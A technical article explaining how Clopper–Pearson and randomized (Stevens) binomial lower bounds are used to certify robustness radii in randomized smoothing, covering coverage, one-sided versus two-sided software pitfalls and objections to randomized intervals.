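# Binomial confidence bounds for certifying randomized-smoothing classifiers

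## What does a smoothing certificate estimate, and why does it need a confidence bound?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers have proposed many heuristic defences, but stronger attacks have since broken most of them. A certificate instead guarantees mathematically that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method the form on which later work has largely built. Its guarantee depends on a single number about the network, which can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from random samples. A confidence bound accounts for the sampling error in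 that estimate.

### From noisy copies to a radius

The construction starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier f, which takes an input x and returns a class. Add Gaussian noise to x, independently in every coordinate and with standard deviation σ, and run f on the noisy copy. Over many such copies f will return some class more often than any other. The smoothed classifier g returns, at x, the class that f is most likely to return under the noise, and the top-class probability p_A is the probability of that class:

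g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

p_A = P(f(x + ε) = g(x))

Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A is above 1/2, then g returns the same class at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the certified radius. (The general theorem also involves the runner-up class; the short formula uses 1 − p_A as an upper limit on that class's probability.) Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.99 gives a radius of about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel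 by 255 intensity levels, or ten pixels by 80 each.

The radius grows with p_A because of a worst-case argument. Suppose that the only known fact about f is that it returns class A with probability p_A when the noise is centred at x. An attacker now shifts the input by δ, and the noise is centred at x + δ instead. Points far out in the direction of δ become more likely than they were, points on the opposite side less likely, and the ratio rises steadily along δ. The most damaging base classifier consistent with p_A therefore puts all its errors where the shift makes them count most, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (Cohen and colleagues prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on optimal hypothesis tests.) That boundary must lie at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, since the original noise has to land on the near side of it with probability p_A. A shift of length ‖δ‖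 uses up part of the distance and leaves class A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 until ‖δ‖ reaches σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The higher p_A is, the further out the boundary sits and the further the attacker has to push.

p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base classifier for which g makes the same prediction everywhere, yet the certified radius at one input can be arbitrarily close to zero. This gap is geometric, so estimating p_A more precisely cannot remove it.

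Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1, so small errors in p_A change the radius most on the inputs with the largest radii. Its values are 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72 at probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Raising p_A from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.63σ to the radius, while the same increase of 0.0009 from 0.6 adds about 0.002σ.

### Why sampling is unavoidable

p_A is the share of the Gaussian noise that falls in the region where f returns the top class. If f is a two-class linear classifier, that region is a half-space and p_A equals Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance from the input to the boundary. A deep network's regions lie in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, and they have no description simple enough to integrate over. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, call the exact probabilities generally intractable. Voráček (2024),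 in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that p_A can be computed exactly when the noise takes only a small number of values, by running the network on every one. This isn't possible with Gaussian noise, which is continuous.

The certifier draws the noise n times and counts the number of noisy copies, k, to which f assigns a chosen class. Each copy receives that class with the same probability, independently of the others, so k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. This model is exact for any network and any input because the certifier generates the noise. The certifier must then infer the probability from the count, with n usually large and the probability often very close to 1.

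### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, CERTIFY, which takes the base classifier, the noise level σ, the input x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and a failure probability α.

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and pick the class that comes up most often.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the number k that receive the class picked in step 1.
3. From k and n, compute a one-sided lower bound L: a number that lies at or below the true probability of the picked class with probability at least 1 − α.
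4. If L is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution function, but any other valid lower bound would also work. When the procedure abstains, the smoothed classifier may well be robust at that input, but the count did not provide enough evidence to establish it.

Their defaults were n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Voráček describes the last two values as standard practice, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still reports results at both. With these settings, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours at that speed. So the number of samples varies a good deal in current work. *Bridging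 the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps n₀ = 100 and α = 0.001 but cuts n to 10,000. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) also uses 100 and 10,000 samples. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use only 50 samples for the class and 1,950 for the certificate.

Steps 1 and 2 use separate samples, a distinction that summaries sometimes drop. Park and colleagues, for instance, describe a single set of n samples that both picks the class and supplies the count. The winner's count is then the largest of several counts, so it tends to be too high and no longer follows the binomial distribution that the bound assumes. Suppose that two classes each have probability exactly 1/2 under the noise. For a class fixed in advance, L exceeds 1/2 in at most a share α of runs. If the same votes also pick the class,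 L exceeds 1/2 whenever either class gets enough votes, and the failure rate doubles to very nearly 2α. With ten equally likely classes, the chance that L overstates the winner's probability is nearly ten times α, although CERTIFY would abstain anyway because no bound would come near 1/2.

Using separate samples for the two steps fixes this with little extra computation. Given the class picked in step 1, its count in the fresh samples is binomial, so the bound is valid. If the true split is 60 to 40, a hundred samples will pick the wrong class about 2% of the time. But that class has a probability below 1/2, so its lower bound will almost certainly be below 1/2 too, and the procedure will abstain. A wrong pick can therefore lose a certificate that the right class would have received, but it doesn't raise the rate of false certificates above α, so none of α has to be reserved for step 1.

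### Why the vote fraction will not do

The natural estimate of p_A is the fraction k/n, whose errors average out to zero. But k/n is too high about half the time, and the formula then returns a radius larger than p_A supports, so k/n can't be the basis of a guarantee. If p_A is 0.99 and n is 100,000, the fraction exceeds 0.99 in just under half of all runs, roughly 500 times the allowed rate of α = 0.001. More samples make the overestimates smaller but no less frequent.

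If every vote agrees, then k/n = 1 and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so the formula gives an infinite radius, meaning that no perturbation of any size can change the answer. Unanimity is weak evidence for such a claim. Suppose that f returns a different class with probability 1 in 100,000 on each noise draw. The true radius is then σ·Φ⁻¹(0.99999), or about 4.26σ, but all votes in a sample of 100,000 agree with probability 0.99999^100,000, so about 37% of runs on this input would give an infinite radius. A usable lower bound on the probability must therefore stay below 1 by some margin even when every vote agrees.

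### What α means

The failure probability α limits how often L exceeds the true probability, and the only randomness is in the noise. If the estimation step is repeated with new noise for the same network, input and class, then at α = 0.001 L is too high in at most one run in a thousand. Once a particular run is over, L either exceeds the true value or it does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common misinterpretation the idea that a reported 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Voráček likewise warns that the guarantee in smoothing applies to the procedure, not to any individual estimate after it has been computed.

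The difference can be drastic. Go back to the input on which two classes split the noise evenly. CERTIFY abstains there in at least 999 runs out of 1,000, as it should. In the few remaining runs it issues a certificate, and every one of those rests on a false bound. Among the certificates for this input the error rate is 100%, and α = 0.001 has held throughout. (A false bound does not prove that an attack exists within the radius, because the formula assumes the worst possible f. It does mean that the certificate has lost its justification.)

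The failure probability α applies to each input separately, which Zargarbashi and colleagues call a pointwise guarantee. They propose a marginal guarantee that takes less computation and limits the average rate of wrong approvals over future inputs. They also write α for that rate, but it is a different quantity. The noise must also be fresh for every query, because an attacker who knew the random draws in advance could look for an input on which those draws give a misleading result. The usual assumption is therefore that the attacker may know everything about the model but not the noise.

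Statisticians judge a bound by its coverage. For a given true probability p, this is the chance that the bound holds:

coverage(p) = P(L(K) ≤ p), where K ~ Binomial(n, p).

Voráček's definition of a valid interval requires coverage of at least 1 − α for every p between 0 and 1. (He calls the interval from L to 1 an "upper" interval, but L is the same lower bound.) Coverage has to hold for every p because p_A is unknown, and good average coverage over many values of p doesn't guarantee good coverage at the p_A of the input being certified. Even if coverage is too low only for p close to 1, the bound is unreliable where the certified radii are largest.

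A bound is conservative if its coverage is above 1 − α. Its guarantee is true, but L is lower than it needs to be, so the certified radius is smaller than the stated risk allows. In the extreme case, a rule that always returns L = 0 has perfect coverage but certifies nothing. A bound undercovers if its coverage is below 1 − α, which makes the stated guarantee false. For example, the raw fraction k/n, used as a lower bound at α = 0.001, has coverage of about one half instead of 0.999. Undercoverage is by far the worse fault for certification because it invalidates the guarantee, which is the only thing that distinguishes a certificate from a heuristic defence. A conservative bound only wastes samples or reduces the certified radius.

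### Two running cases

Two counts serve as test cases for every bound from here on, both with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. In the first, all the votes agree, so k = 100,000. In the second, k = 99,000, and the classifier assigns the remaining 1,000 noisy copies to other classes.

For a given bound, σ, n and α, the certified radius is largest when all n votes go to the same class. When Cohen and colleagues plotted the share of test images certified at each radius, the curves dropped abruptly to zero at this maximum. A unanimous count is also the hardest case for any formula that relies on the observed spread of the votes, because the votes have no spread.

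With 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the fraction is 0.99 and the radius from the raw fraction would be 2.33σ. Here the sample does contain information about its own variability. If p_A really is 0.99, the count varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 31 votes, which corresponds to 0.0003 in the fraction and about 0.012σ in the raw radius. Horváth and colleagues derive the whole distribution of reported radii by computing the radius for each possible count k and assigning it the binomial probability of k. Every radius is proportional to σ, so σ drops out of any comparison between bounds, and radii can stay in units of σ.

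## How does the Clopper–Pearson bound work, and in what sense is it exact?

CERTIFY needs a lower bound that holds for any true top-class probability. The usual choice is the confidence interval for a binomial proportion that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes it as by far the most widely used exact interval. Constructing it requires only the binomial distribution and a hypothesis test.

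### Inverting a test

In the first running case, all 100,000 votes agree. If p_A were 0.9999, the chance of a unanimous count would be 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.000045. This is below α = 0.001, so the test rejects 0.9999 as too low. If p_A were 0.99995, the chance would be about 0.0067, which is above α, so the test cannot reject that value. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the boundary between the values the test rejects and those it doesn't, so here it lies between 0.9999 and 0.99995.

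For a general count k, the test asks how likely a count of k or more would be under a proposed p. Higher counts belong in the sum because they would speak even more strongly against a low p. The probability of exactly k would be a poor yardstick, since with this many votes every single count is improbable. (At p = 0.99 the likeliest count, 99,000, comes up in only about 1.3% of runs.) The test keeps p if the tail probability exceeds α, and the bound is the lower end of what it keeps:

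L(k) = inf{p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α}.

This works as a bound only if the values of p that the test keeps form an unbroken interval reaching up to 1. To see that they do, we can simulate the n votes by drawing n independent numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting a vote for the class whenever a number is at most p. If we keep the same numbers and raise p, votes can switch to the class but not away from it, so the chance of k or more votes for the class rises with p. The test therefore rejects every value below L(k) and keeps every value above it. When k is at least 1, the tail probability at L(k) equals α.

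The uniform numbers also give a formula. The class receives at least k votes exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a beta distribution, one of a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n − k + 1. So

P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = P(Beta(k, n − k + 1) ≤ p),

and setting the right-hand side equal to α gives

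L(k) = Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1),

the α-quantile of that beta distribution. As Thulin notes, the identity turns the search for the bound into the inversion of a beta distribution function, which most statistical software can do. If k = 0, the tail probability is 1 for every p, so the test rejects nothing and the bound is 0.

When every vote agrees, the formula collapses to something simpler. A count of n or more is a count of exactly n, which has probability pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = α gives

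L(n) = α^(1/n).

### The bound in the two running cases

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound for a unanimous count is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931. This is closely approximated by 1 − ln(1/α)/n, which here is 1 − 6.91/n. A sample with no dissenting votes is therefore still compatible, at this level, with a classifier that would produce 6.91 of them on average. Doubling n halves the distance between the bound and 1. Making α ten times smaller only raises the 6.91 to 9.21, so a stricter failure probability lowers the bound only slightly. This fits the observation of Cohen and colleagues that their certified accuracies were not very sensitive to α.

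For 99,000 votes out of 100,000 the bound is the 0.001-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 99,000 and 1,001, which is about 0.98899. There is no closed form for this count, but Thulin derives an expansion that shows what the number consists of. Write p̂ for k/n and z for the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (3.09 at α = 0.001). The one-sided version of his expansion is then

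L ≈ p̂ − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) − [2(p̂ − 1/2)z² + 1 + p̂]/(3n).

Here that comes to 0.99 − 0.000972 − 0.000038 = 0.98899. The first subtraction is the ordinary sampling error, 3.09 standard deviations of about 31 votes each, or 97 votes. The second, about 4 votes, corrects for the binomial distribution's skew when the probability is near 1 and for the fact that votes are counted in whole numbers, neither of which the normal curve captures. Together they allow for 1,101 dissenting votes per 100,000, compared with 1,000 in the sample.

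### Why the coverage never falls below 1 − α

The proof takes a few lines. Fix the true probability p, and let c be the smallest count for which P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ c) ≤ α. The bound fails if L(K) > p for the count K that the certifier happens to draw. But L(K) > p means that the test rejected p on seeing K, so K is one of the counts whose upper tail under p is at most α, and hence K ≥ c. By the choice of c, that happens with probability at most α. (If no count is high enough for the test to reject p, the bound cannot fail at this p at all.)

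The argument doesn't depend on the size of n or on how close p is to 1. It assumes that n was fixed in advance and that the count is binomial, and both assumptions hold in CERTIFY. Thulin considers an exact method reasonable when people can be sure that the binomial model holds.

### What "exact" means

The Clopper–Pearson bound is exact because it is calculated from the binomial distribution itself, not from a normal or other approximation. In Thulin's usage, an exact method has coverage of at least 1 − α for every p, while an approximate method may have lower coverage for some values of p but be about right on average. The word "exact" has misled people, since the bound doesn't necessarily fail in exactly a share α of runs. Voráček also objects to the name because the interval is conservative.

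His smallest example has two votes and α = 0.05. The bound is 0 if the class gets no votes, 0.025 if it gets one and 0.224 if it gets two. If the true p is just below 0.224, the bound exceeds p only when both votes go to the class. This has probability p², or about 0.05, so the coverage is about 0.95, the nominal level. At p = 0.1 the same event has probability 0.01 and the coverage is 0.99. For p above 0.224 the coverage is 1, because none of the three bounds is that high. At p = 0.02 a single vote is enough to push the bound above p, and the coverage is 0.96. Once p passes 0.025, two votes are needed and the coverage jumps to 0.999, so a plot of coverage against p has a sawtooth shape.

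Coverage exceeds 1 − α at almost every p because a count of n votes has only n + 1 possible values. The procedure can therefore return only n + 1 different bounds, and, as Voráček points out, its coverage can equal 1 − α for at most n + 1 values of p. His plot for n = 100 and α = 0.001 shows coverage of 1 for every p above roughly 0.93, which is 0.001^(1/100). With these settings, the procedure would never return too high a bound for a classifier that is right on 95% of noisy copies.

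At n = 100,000, the sawtooth in the coverage probability is nearly smooth over most of the range of p_A, but close to 1 its jumps are as large as at smaller n. To see this, write p_A = 1 − λ/n, so that λ is the average number of votes for other classes in a sample. For large n and small λ, the number of such votes closely follows a Poisson distribution, under which the probability of none is e^(−λ) and the probability of at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ).

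While λ is below 6.91, p_A is above 0.999931, the highest bound the procedure can return, so the failure rate is zero. Once λ passes 6.91, a unanimous sample gives a bound that is too high. Such a sample has probability 0.001 at that point, so the failure rate jumps to the maximum allowed. As λ rises further, unanimous samples become rarer and the failure rate falls, reaching about 0.0001 at λ = 9.23. At that point, a sample with one dissenting vote also starts to give a bound that is too high, and the failure rate jumps back to 0.001.

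| Average number of dissenting votes, λ | The bound is too high when the sample has | Failure rate as λ rises through the range |
|---|---|---|
| below 6.91 | (never) | 0 |
| 6.91 to 9.23 | no dissenting votes | from 0.001 down to 0.0001 |
| 9.23 to 11.23 | at most one | from 0.001 down to 0.00016 |
| 11.23 to 13.06 | at most two | from 0.001 down to 0.00021 |

The teeth become shallower as λ grows, because each additional count then carries a smaller part of the tail. Around λ = 1,100, where the bound for the second running case lies, the failure rate stays between roughly 0.0009 and 0.001. Thulin's expansion for the average length of the two-sided interval agrees with this. Its leading term is the usual 2z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z now taken at α/2, and the next term is 1/n, the width of a single vote shared between the two ends. Half a vote in 100,000 is a trivial price for a guarantee. (The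 expansion holds for a fixed p as n grows, so it does not describe the first few teeth next to 1.)

The earlier example of a network that errs on one noise draw in 100,000 has λ = 1, which is on the flat stretch. Even a unanimous sample gives a bound of only 0.999931, below the true value of 0.99999. The bound therefore holds in every run for this input, although the user allowed it to fail in one run in a thousand.

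### Whether another bound could do better

Statisticians have often called exact intervals too conservative, and much of the methodological literature prefers approximate ones. Thulin reports, however, that practitioners use exact intervals widely and that some regulatory authorities require them. For a smoothing certificate, it is more useful to know that no valid rule can reduce this conservatism if it is deterministic and its lower bound never decreases as the count increases.

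Any valid rule M of this kind must lie at or below Clopper–Pearson at every count. Suppose instead that M(k) > L(k) for some count k, and choose a p between the two values. Because M does not decrease as the count rises, every count of k or more gives a bound above p. So at this p, M fails with probability at least P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k). That probability exceeds α because p is above L(k), the point at which it crosses α, so M is not valid.

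Voráček states more broadly, without a proof, that the intervals are the shortest possible among deterministic ones. The condition that the rule must not decrease matters, but only slightly. A rule that violated it could return 0 for a unanimous sample. Since a lower bound of 0 is never wrong, the rule could then raise the bound for a single dissenting vote from 1 − 9.23/n to 1 − 9.12/n without exceeding the allowed error probability. At n = 100,000 the gain is about 0.000001, and the rule would certify nothing from a unanimous sample, which is the strongest possible evidence.

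For the unanimous count, the argument doesn't need the condition, since no higher count exists. Cohen and colleagues described α^(1/n) as the tightest lower bound to their knowledge, and it is the tightest deterministic one. If a deterministic rule returned anything higher for n agreeing votes, then for some p just above α^(1/n) it would fail whenever all n votes agreed, which happens with probability pⁿ, greater than α. Only a randomized bound, which adds a random draw of its own, can be tighter.

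Some exact two-sided intervals are shorter than Clopper and Pearson's. Theirs allows a risk of α/2 at each end, and the others are shorter because they divide the risk unevenly. Thulin lists their drawbacks. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval is the shortest exact interval, but its 90% version need not fit inside its 95% version. Sterne's and Blaker's procedures can each return two separate intervals. A certifier only needs to avoid overestimating p_A and already puts all of α at the lower end, so dividing the risk differently would not help.

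### One-sided bounds from two-sided software

The difference between one-sided and two-sided intervals causes trouble in code. The software that Cohen and colleagues released puts the whole procedure into a class named Smooth, in a file called core.py, and relies on statsmodels, an open-source statistics library for Python. The listing in Ecosyste.ms' *Provable adversarial robustness at ImageNet scale* reproduces the instructions for it. Microsoft's *core.py*, a file in a later repository, contains a class of the same name whose certify function takes the same arguments, and it computes the bound in one line:

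`proportion_confint(NA, N, alpha=2 * alpha, method="beta")[0]`

NA is the count k, and N is the number of samples. The method "beta" selects Clopper–Pearson, and the [0] at the end takes the lower end of the interval. The code doubles alpha because the library function returns a two-sided interval. According to the statsmodels documentation, the "beta" interval uses alpha/2 in each tail, so passing 2α leaves the full α for the lower tail. The library splits alpha this way even when k = N, where the upper end is 1 and cannot fall below the true probability. In a GitHub discussion about adding one-sided intervals to the function, the developers agreed that a one-sided interval is one side of the two-sided interval at doubled alpha.

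The common mistake is to pass α instead of 2α. The lower tail then gets 0.0005, and the bounds in the two running cases fall from 0.999931 to 0.999924 and from 0.98899 to 0.98892. The certificates remain valid but are smaller than they need to be, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. With the wrong setting, a unanimous sample would have to be 10% larger to reach 0.999931, since ln(2,000) is 1.10 times ln(1,000). The second case would need about 13% more samples. That is a noticeable waste for a procedure that runs a large network 100,000 times per image.

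The reverse mistake, doubling α when the interval is already one-sided, is worse, and a change to statsmodels has made it easier to commit. The function originally had no one-sided option, so callers had to double α. Newer documentation lists an "alternative" argument that requests a one-sided interval directly. Anyone who uses it but keeps the old factor of 2 will compute the bound at α = 0.002. The bound for a unanimous sample then rises to 0.999938, and for some inputs the true failure rate is twice the stated one.

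Doubling α also assumes that the interval splits its risk of error equally between the two ends. According to the same GitHub discussion, the library's "binom_test" method is an exception because it inverts a different test and has different one-sided intervals. If the split is unequal, the lower end of an interval at 2α could fail with any probability up to 2α. Leaving out the method argument is no safer, because the function then defaults to the normal approximation.

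The documentation does little to prevent such mistakes. In Microsoft's file, the comments on one function call alpha the failure probability, while those on another call it the confidence level.

Clopper–Pearson has nevertheless remained the default. In 2024 Voráček called it a standard component of smoothing pipelines while proposing to replace it. The 2026 papers that keep the settings of Cohen and colleagues don't necessarily use the same bound, but anyone who starts from a copy of the Smooth class gets Clopper–Pearson unless they change it.

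## Can the slack in the Clopper–Pearson bound be removed?

Adding a random draw to the procedure removes the slack completely, which no deterministic function of the count can do. Agresti and Gottard (2006), in *Reducing Conservatism of Exact Small-Sample Methods of Inference for Discrete Data*, give an example of where the slack comes from. Suppose the possible p-values of a test at level 0.05 are 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and so on, where a p-value is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The test rejects only on the most extreme outcome, so it rejects a true hypothesis 2% of the time, not 5%. If it also rejected on the next outcome, the rate would rise to 6%, above the 5% limit.

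Randomizing the test removes this slack. The next outcome has probability 0.04, so if the test uses a random number to reject on it three times out of four, the error rate rises by 3 percentage points to exactly 5%. Clopper–Pearson leaves part of α unused in the same way at almost every p because vote counts are whole numbers.

### The randomized bound

W. L. Stevens applied this idea to the binomial distribution in 1950, and Voráček brought it to randomized smoothing in 2024. The certifier counts the votes as before, draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

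L(k, W) = inf{p : P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W·P(Binomial(n, p) = k) > α}.

Clopper–Pearson includes the whole probability of the observed count in the tail, while Stevens includes only the fraction W of it. The two bounds are equal at W = 1. As W falls towards 0, the randomized bound rises towards the Clopper–Pearson bound for k + 1 votes, so it is never below the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same votes. Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, describes the same construction as adding a uniform random number to the count, which spreads each count over a continuous range of values below the range for the next count.

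To see why the coverage becomes exact, fix the true p and divide a line of length 1 into n + 1 segments, one for each possible count. Each segment is as long as its count is probable, and the highest count comes first. The votes pick a segment with probability equal to its length, and W picks a point uniformly within that segment, so the point is uniform over the whole line. Its distance from the start of the line is

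P(Binomial(n, p) > K) + W·P(Binomial(n, p) = K),

which is the quantity the bound compares with α. Like the ordinary tail probability, it rises with p, so the bound exceeds the true p only when this distance is at most α. A uniform point lands there with probability α. The coverage is therefore 1 − α at every p below 1. (At p = 1 no bound can be too high.)

Voráček checks this on the example with two votes and α = 0.05, where the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most 0.224. If p is 0.5, the randomized bound exceeds p only if both votes go to the class, which has probability 0.25, and W is at most 0.2. The probability of both is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which equals α.

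The randomized bound does fail more often than Clopper–Pearson. For the network that errs on one noise draw in 100,000, Clopper–Pearson at n = 100,000 never fails. The randomized bound is too high when the votes are unanimous, which happens in about 37% of runs, and W is also below about 0.0027. That makes one failure in a thousand runs, the full rate that α allows, and in return the user gets a higher bound.

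### Why no valid bound does better

A lower bound is more useful the more often it excludes values below the true p. Voráček proves that no valid lower bound, deterministic or randomized, excludes any such value more often than this one.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies the radius formula. Take a true probability p and a lower value q. Any lower bound supplies a test of q: reject q if the bound comes out above it. If the bound is valid, this test rejects with probability at most α when q is the truth. The lemma identifies the test that, within this limit, rejects q most often when p is the truth. It rejects on the outcomes that are most probable under p relative to q. For k votes out of n the ratio of the two probabilities is

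(p/q)^k · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − k),

which grows with k because p is larger than q. The best test therefore rejects on the highest counts, works downwards until it has used up α, and randomizes on the count where α runs out. The randomized bound carries out exactly this test for every q. It doesn't need to know p, since the ranking of the counts is the same for every p above q.

The randomized bound therefore also has the smallest average shortfall below the true p. Voráček calls it the ultimate solution to the standard estimation problem in smoothing, which is fair if n is fixed in advance and each vote counts either for or against the class. One of his two sequential methods, which do not fix n in advance, uses the same bound as a component.

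### How much the draw changes

For a unanimous count, no higher count exists and the condition reduces to W·pⁿ > α. The bound is

L(n, W) = (α/W)^(1/n).

The table gives its values at n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, along with those for 99,000 votes. It also expresses each bound as the number of dissenting votes it allows per 100,000.

| W | Bound, all votes agree | Dissenting votes allowed for | Bound, 99,000 votes agree | Dissenting votes allowed for |
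|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.999931 | 6.9 | 0.988989 | 1,101.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.999938 | 6.2 | 0.988995 | 1,100.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.999954 | 4.6 | 0.988999 | 1,100.1 |

With 99,000 votes, the draw can raise the bound by at most about 0.00001, or one vote's worth, and raises it by half that on average. For a unanimous count, the average gain is one vote, which lowers the allowance from 6.9 to 5.9, but the gain can be much larger when W is small. If W is at most α, no p below 1 satisfies the condition, so the bound is 1 and the certified radius is infinite. A unanimous count therefore yields an infinite radius with probability α, here 1 in 1,000, regardless of the number of samples.

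Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, measures how far the draw can move one end of Stevens's two-sided interval. With 2 successes in 10 trials, the upper end can move by 0.111, or 23% of the interval's average length. With 40 in 200, it can move by only 0.005, or 4.5%. The same figures hold for the lower end with 8 in 10 and 160 in 200. When the count is unanimous, however, the draw can move the bound across the entire distance from Clopper–Pearson to 1 for any n, although that distance shrinks as n grows.

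### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Voráček compared the two bounds on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. He smoothed a pretrained ResNet-110 with σ = 0.12 and certified every twentieth test image, 500 in all, at α = 0.001. He then plotted the share of images certified at each radius. The two curves differ mainly at the largest radii, where the Clopper–Pearson curve drops sharply.

That drop comes from the images with unanimous counts, which all share the maximum radius under Clopper–Pearson. The randomized bound varies among these images, with half getting a bound above 0.999938 and a tenth getting one above 0.999954. These differences visibly change the radius because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. On images with more dissenting votes, the random draw changes the bound by less than one vote would, so the radius hardly changes.

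Two images with unanimous counts give the certifier identical evidence, so if one has a larger radius in the longer tail, the only reason is a smaller W. The randomized curve describes the network better on average, since Clopper–Pearson understates the radius of every image with a unanimous count, but it doesn't show which of those images are more robust. Even if all 500 counts had been unanimous, the expected number of infinite certificates would have been only 0.5.

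### Objections to the draw

Statisticians have known about the randomized interval for more than seventy years but have hardly used it. Stevens expected most people to find the additional randomness "repugnant". He argued that it replaces uncertainty about the interval's true coverage, so statisticians no longer have to err on the safe side. Agresti and Gottard quote this defence, but report that in practice "no one seriously considers using" the interval.

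Kabaila sets out the usual objections to randomized intervals. Two scientists who analyse the same data will get different intervals because of a number that has nothing to do with the problem. He adds that many statisticians want an inference to be conditional on any part of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. W is such a part, and conditioning on it leaves only the votes, which removes the case for the randomized interval. For example, anyone who sees that an infinite certificate was issued with W = 0.0005 knows that its size is due to luck.

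Disagreement between runs matters less in smoothing than in a medical trial, because smoothing generates its own data and two runs with different noise already give different certificates. When p_A is 0.99, the noise changes the count by about 31 votes from run to run, and W adds less than one vote to that. But if p_A is so close to 1 that nearly every run is unanimous, W causes almost all the variation.

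Thulin also considers the defence of randomized intervals that simulation-based methods such as the bootstrap depend on random numbers too. He answers that more computing can make the effect of the draws on those methods arbitrarily small, whereas the effect on a randomized interval has a fixed minimum for a given n. A certifier can raise n by computing more, but a trial with a fixed number of patients cannot. Raising n shrinks the typical effect of W, but does not reduce the one-in-a-thousand chance that a unanimous count gets a bound of 1.

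A bigger problem is that a user who dislikes a certificate can redraw W without rerunning the network and keep the best result. With ten draws, the failure probability for p_A near 1 rises from 0.1% to almost 1%. With a thousand draws, a unanimous count has a 63% chance of producing an infinite certificate. Rerunning the noise until the count looks good also breaks the guarantee, but each attempt takes another 100,000 runs of the network, and with Clopper–Pearson the bound can never exceed 0.999931, however many attempts the user makes.

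### Can the user be tied to one draw?

Fixing W in advance preserves the guarantee only if the user draws W at random before seeing the votes and keeps that value, because W is then still uniform and independent of the votes. If the user chooses the value instead, the guarantee fails. For example, with W set to 0.1 and a true p just below 0.999954, 1% of runs produce a unanimous count and therefore a bound that is too high.

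However, each input needs its own draw of W. If the same W is used for a whole test set, each certificate still has failure probability α on its own, but the failures are correlated. In one test set out of a thousand, every image with a unanimous count would get an infinite radius.

Publishing the seed of the random number generator lets other people reproduce the certificate, but they still can't tell how many seeds the user tried first. Kabaila raises the possibility of a public registry. A reputable organisation would supply each project with a number from a physical source such as thermal noise, and would permanently list the user, the project and the number. Repeated requests would then be visible, provided someone checks the list and users cannot disguise one project as several.

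Kabaila also shows that a fixed sequence can replace the random draws, even one with an obvious pattern, as long as its values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The long-run failure rate is still correct over repetitions of the same experiment. This guarantee is too weak for certification, because each input has its own p_A and someone who knew the sequence could exploit the procedure by submitting a chosen input when the next W was tiny.

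The votes can also supply the random number. For a given count, every order of the votes is equally likely, whatever p is. In 1987, E. L. Korn proposed ranking the possible orders and converting the rank of the observed one into W, so that two people with the same sequence of votes get the same interval. Thulin objects that reading the sequence from right to left may give a different interval. A more serious difficulty for smoothing is that a unanimous count has only one possible order. For such a count, the lower bound in the valid version that Kabaila works out is the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the method gains nothing on the inputs where the randomized bound helps most.

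Geyer and Meeden suggested in 2005 that statisticians skip the draw and report the whole range of possible results with their probabilities. Agresti and Gottard give a simpler way to construct such a "fuzzy" interval. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the certifier could report a 15% probability that a draw would put the bound above 0.99995. This is reproducible, but a user who has to decide whether an input is certified at a given radius still needs a draw.

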